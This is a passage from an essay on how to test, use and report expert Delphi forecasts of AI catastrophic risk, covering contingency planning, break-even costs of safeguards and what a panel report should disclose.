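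Policy also complicates the test, because the expected number of 2.1 is for business as usual, and governments and companies will surely have added some safeguards by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, the minimum values are 10% for five risks and 5% for the other 19. The expected number is then 1.45, and the chance of none is 22% if the risks are independent. If nothing terrible happens, defenders of the Delphi could credit the safeguards, while critics could say the estimates were too high. Someone should therefore decide in advance which policies would count as business as usual.

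The test also needs rules on whether losses that build up over several years count as a catastrophe, and whether one disaster can count under two risks. A small group of judges could set these rules now, before anyone knows which side each rule will favour.

The lower levels of harm would make a better test than catastrophe does. In 2030, judges could record the level of harm that each of the 24 risks had reached, presumably between minor and severe for most, and check how many of the 100 points the panel had given that level. If the panel gave the actual levels very few points, readers would have good reason to distrust its figures for catastrophe. But even if the panel did well, readers would still not know whether its skill carries over to catastrophe.

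### Plans or probabilities?

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for calibrated numbers. They call forecasts "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". A planner who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any particular policy would change that chance, and two people who accept the same forecast may act differently because they value safety and innovation differently.

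They recommend contingency plans with triggers for reviewing them, rather than a single probability. Possible triggers include an AI system completing weeks-long software projects by itself and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Some decisions don't need a forecast. For example, governments can retrain workers in response to job losses they observe, and keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

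A great advantage of this approach is that it still works if the experts are badly calibrated. But it still involves some judgements of probability. A government can't prepare for everything, so it has to judge roughly which scenarios are likely enough to spend money on. A government that waits for a trigger before acting also needs some idea of how much time will be left once the trigger appears. If AI systems are already doing most AI research by then, it may be too late to set up a new safety agency.

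The case for numbers is strongest when someone has to set a limit. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators couldn't enforce a rule that such failures must be "very unlikely". Numbers also make mistakes easier to spot. If a model predicts that AI will make cybercrime losses ten times as large and they barely change, the model is probably wrong. A prediction of "significantly larger" losses is harder to test because it could refer to a wide range of increases.

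Saeri and colleagues apply a risk limit when they call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable under many frameworks. But nobody has been able to test the accuracy of the Delphi's figures, whereas aircraft engineers can test a part thousands of times.

The accuracy a decision needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 4%, because half of 4% of $100 billion is $2 billion. The Delphi's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would justify it, and so would an estimate a third as large. If the safeguard cost $8 billion, the break-even point would be 16%, and the smaller estimate would no longer justify it. RAND's advice therefore suits cheap precautions against very large losses, where any believable estimate leads to the same decision. Expensive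 or restrictive measures need better estimates, or an open admission that the decision depends on how cautious the government wants to be.

A ranking is sometimes enough. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree about yearly damage and still agree on which safeguards would reduce it most. The Delphi's ranking of risks is less helpful than it looks because its five most severe risks had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts also didn't rate particular safeguards, so we can't tell from their answers where money would do the most good.

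Regulators may soon have to deal with the problem. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

### What should a panel report disclose?

Until someone finds a way to calibrate these judgements, readers have to assess each panel themselves, and they can do so only if the organisers publish enough information. The table lists the most important information and whether the MIT and Queensland Delphi, one of the more open studies, provides it.

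| What to disclose | Why readers need it | In the Delphi? |
|---|---|---|
| How many people the organisers invited, by which route, and how many answered | To judge how strongly the respondents selected themselves | For two of four routes |
| How many experts answered each question | To see which averages depend on a few people | Yes, from 34 to 163 |
| The exact wording, scales and assumptions | To know what the experts were rating | Yes |
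| Every answer, without names | To recalculate medians and look for camps | Yes, the data are public |
| The panel's results on questions with known answers | To see whether its probabilities have been reliable before | No, it had no such questions |
| The chance that at least one of the risks leads to catastrophe | To combine the separate risks | No |
| A rule for deciding later what happened | To score the estimates | Only partly, through the severity scale |
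| Who paid, and what influence they had | To judge conflicts of interest | Yes, an Australian bank that reviewed the design |
| What the organisers used AI for | To spot errors or similarities that come from a model | Yes, including summaries of experts' comments |

If organisers adjust the answers, they should also print the original figures, as Bright Line Watch does. It also dates its forecasts and keeps resolved and cancelled questions on the page, so nobody can remove embarrassing ones unnoticed.

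Full publication could be dangerous for some topics, such as the steps of a biological attack. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. A panel could, for instance, publish its methods and overall results and show the sensitive reasoning only to independent reviewers.

Most of these items require little from the organisers, who can add several after the survey has closed. But only the experts can answer test questions and give a combined probability, so organisers who want anyone to be able to check their panel in 2030 have to include both in the questionnaire from the start.
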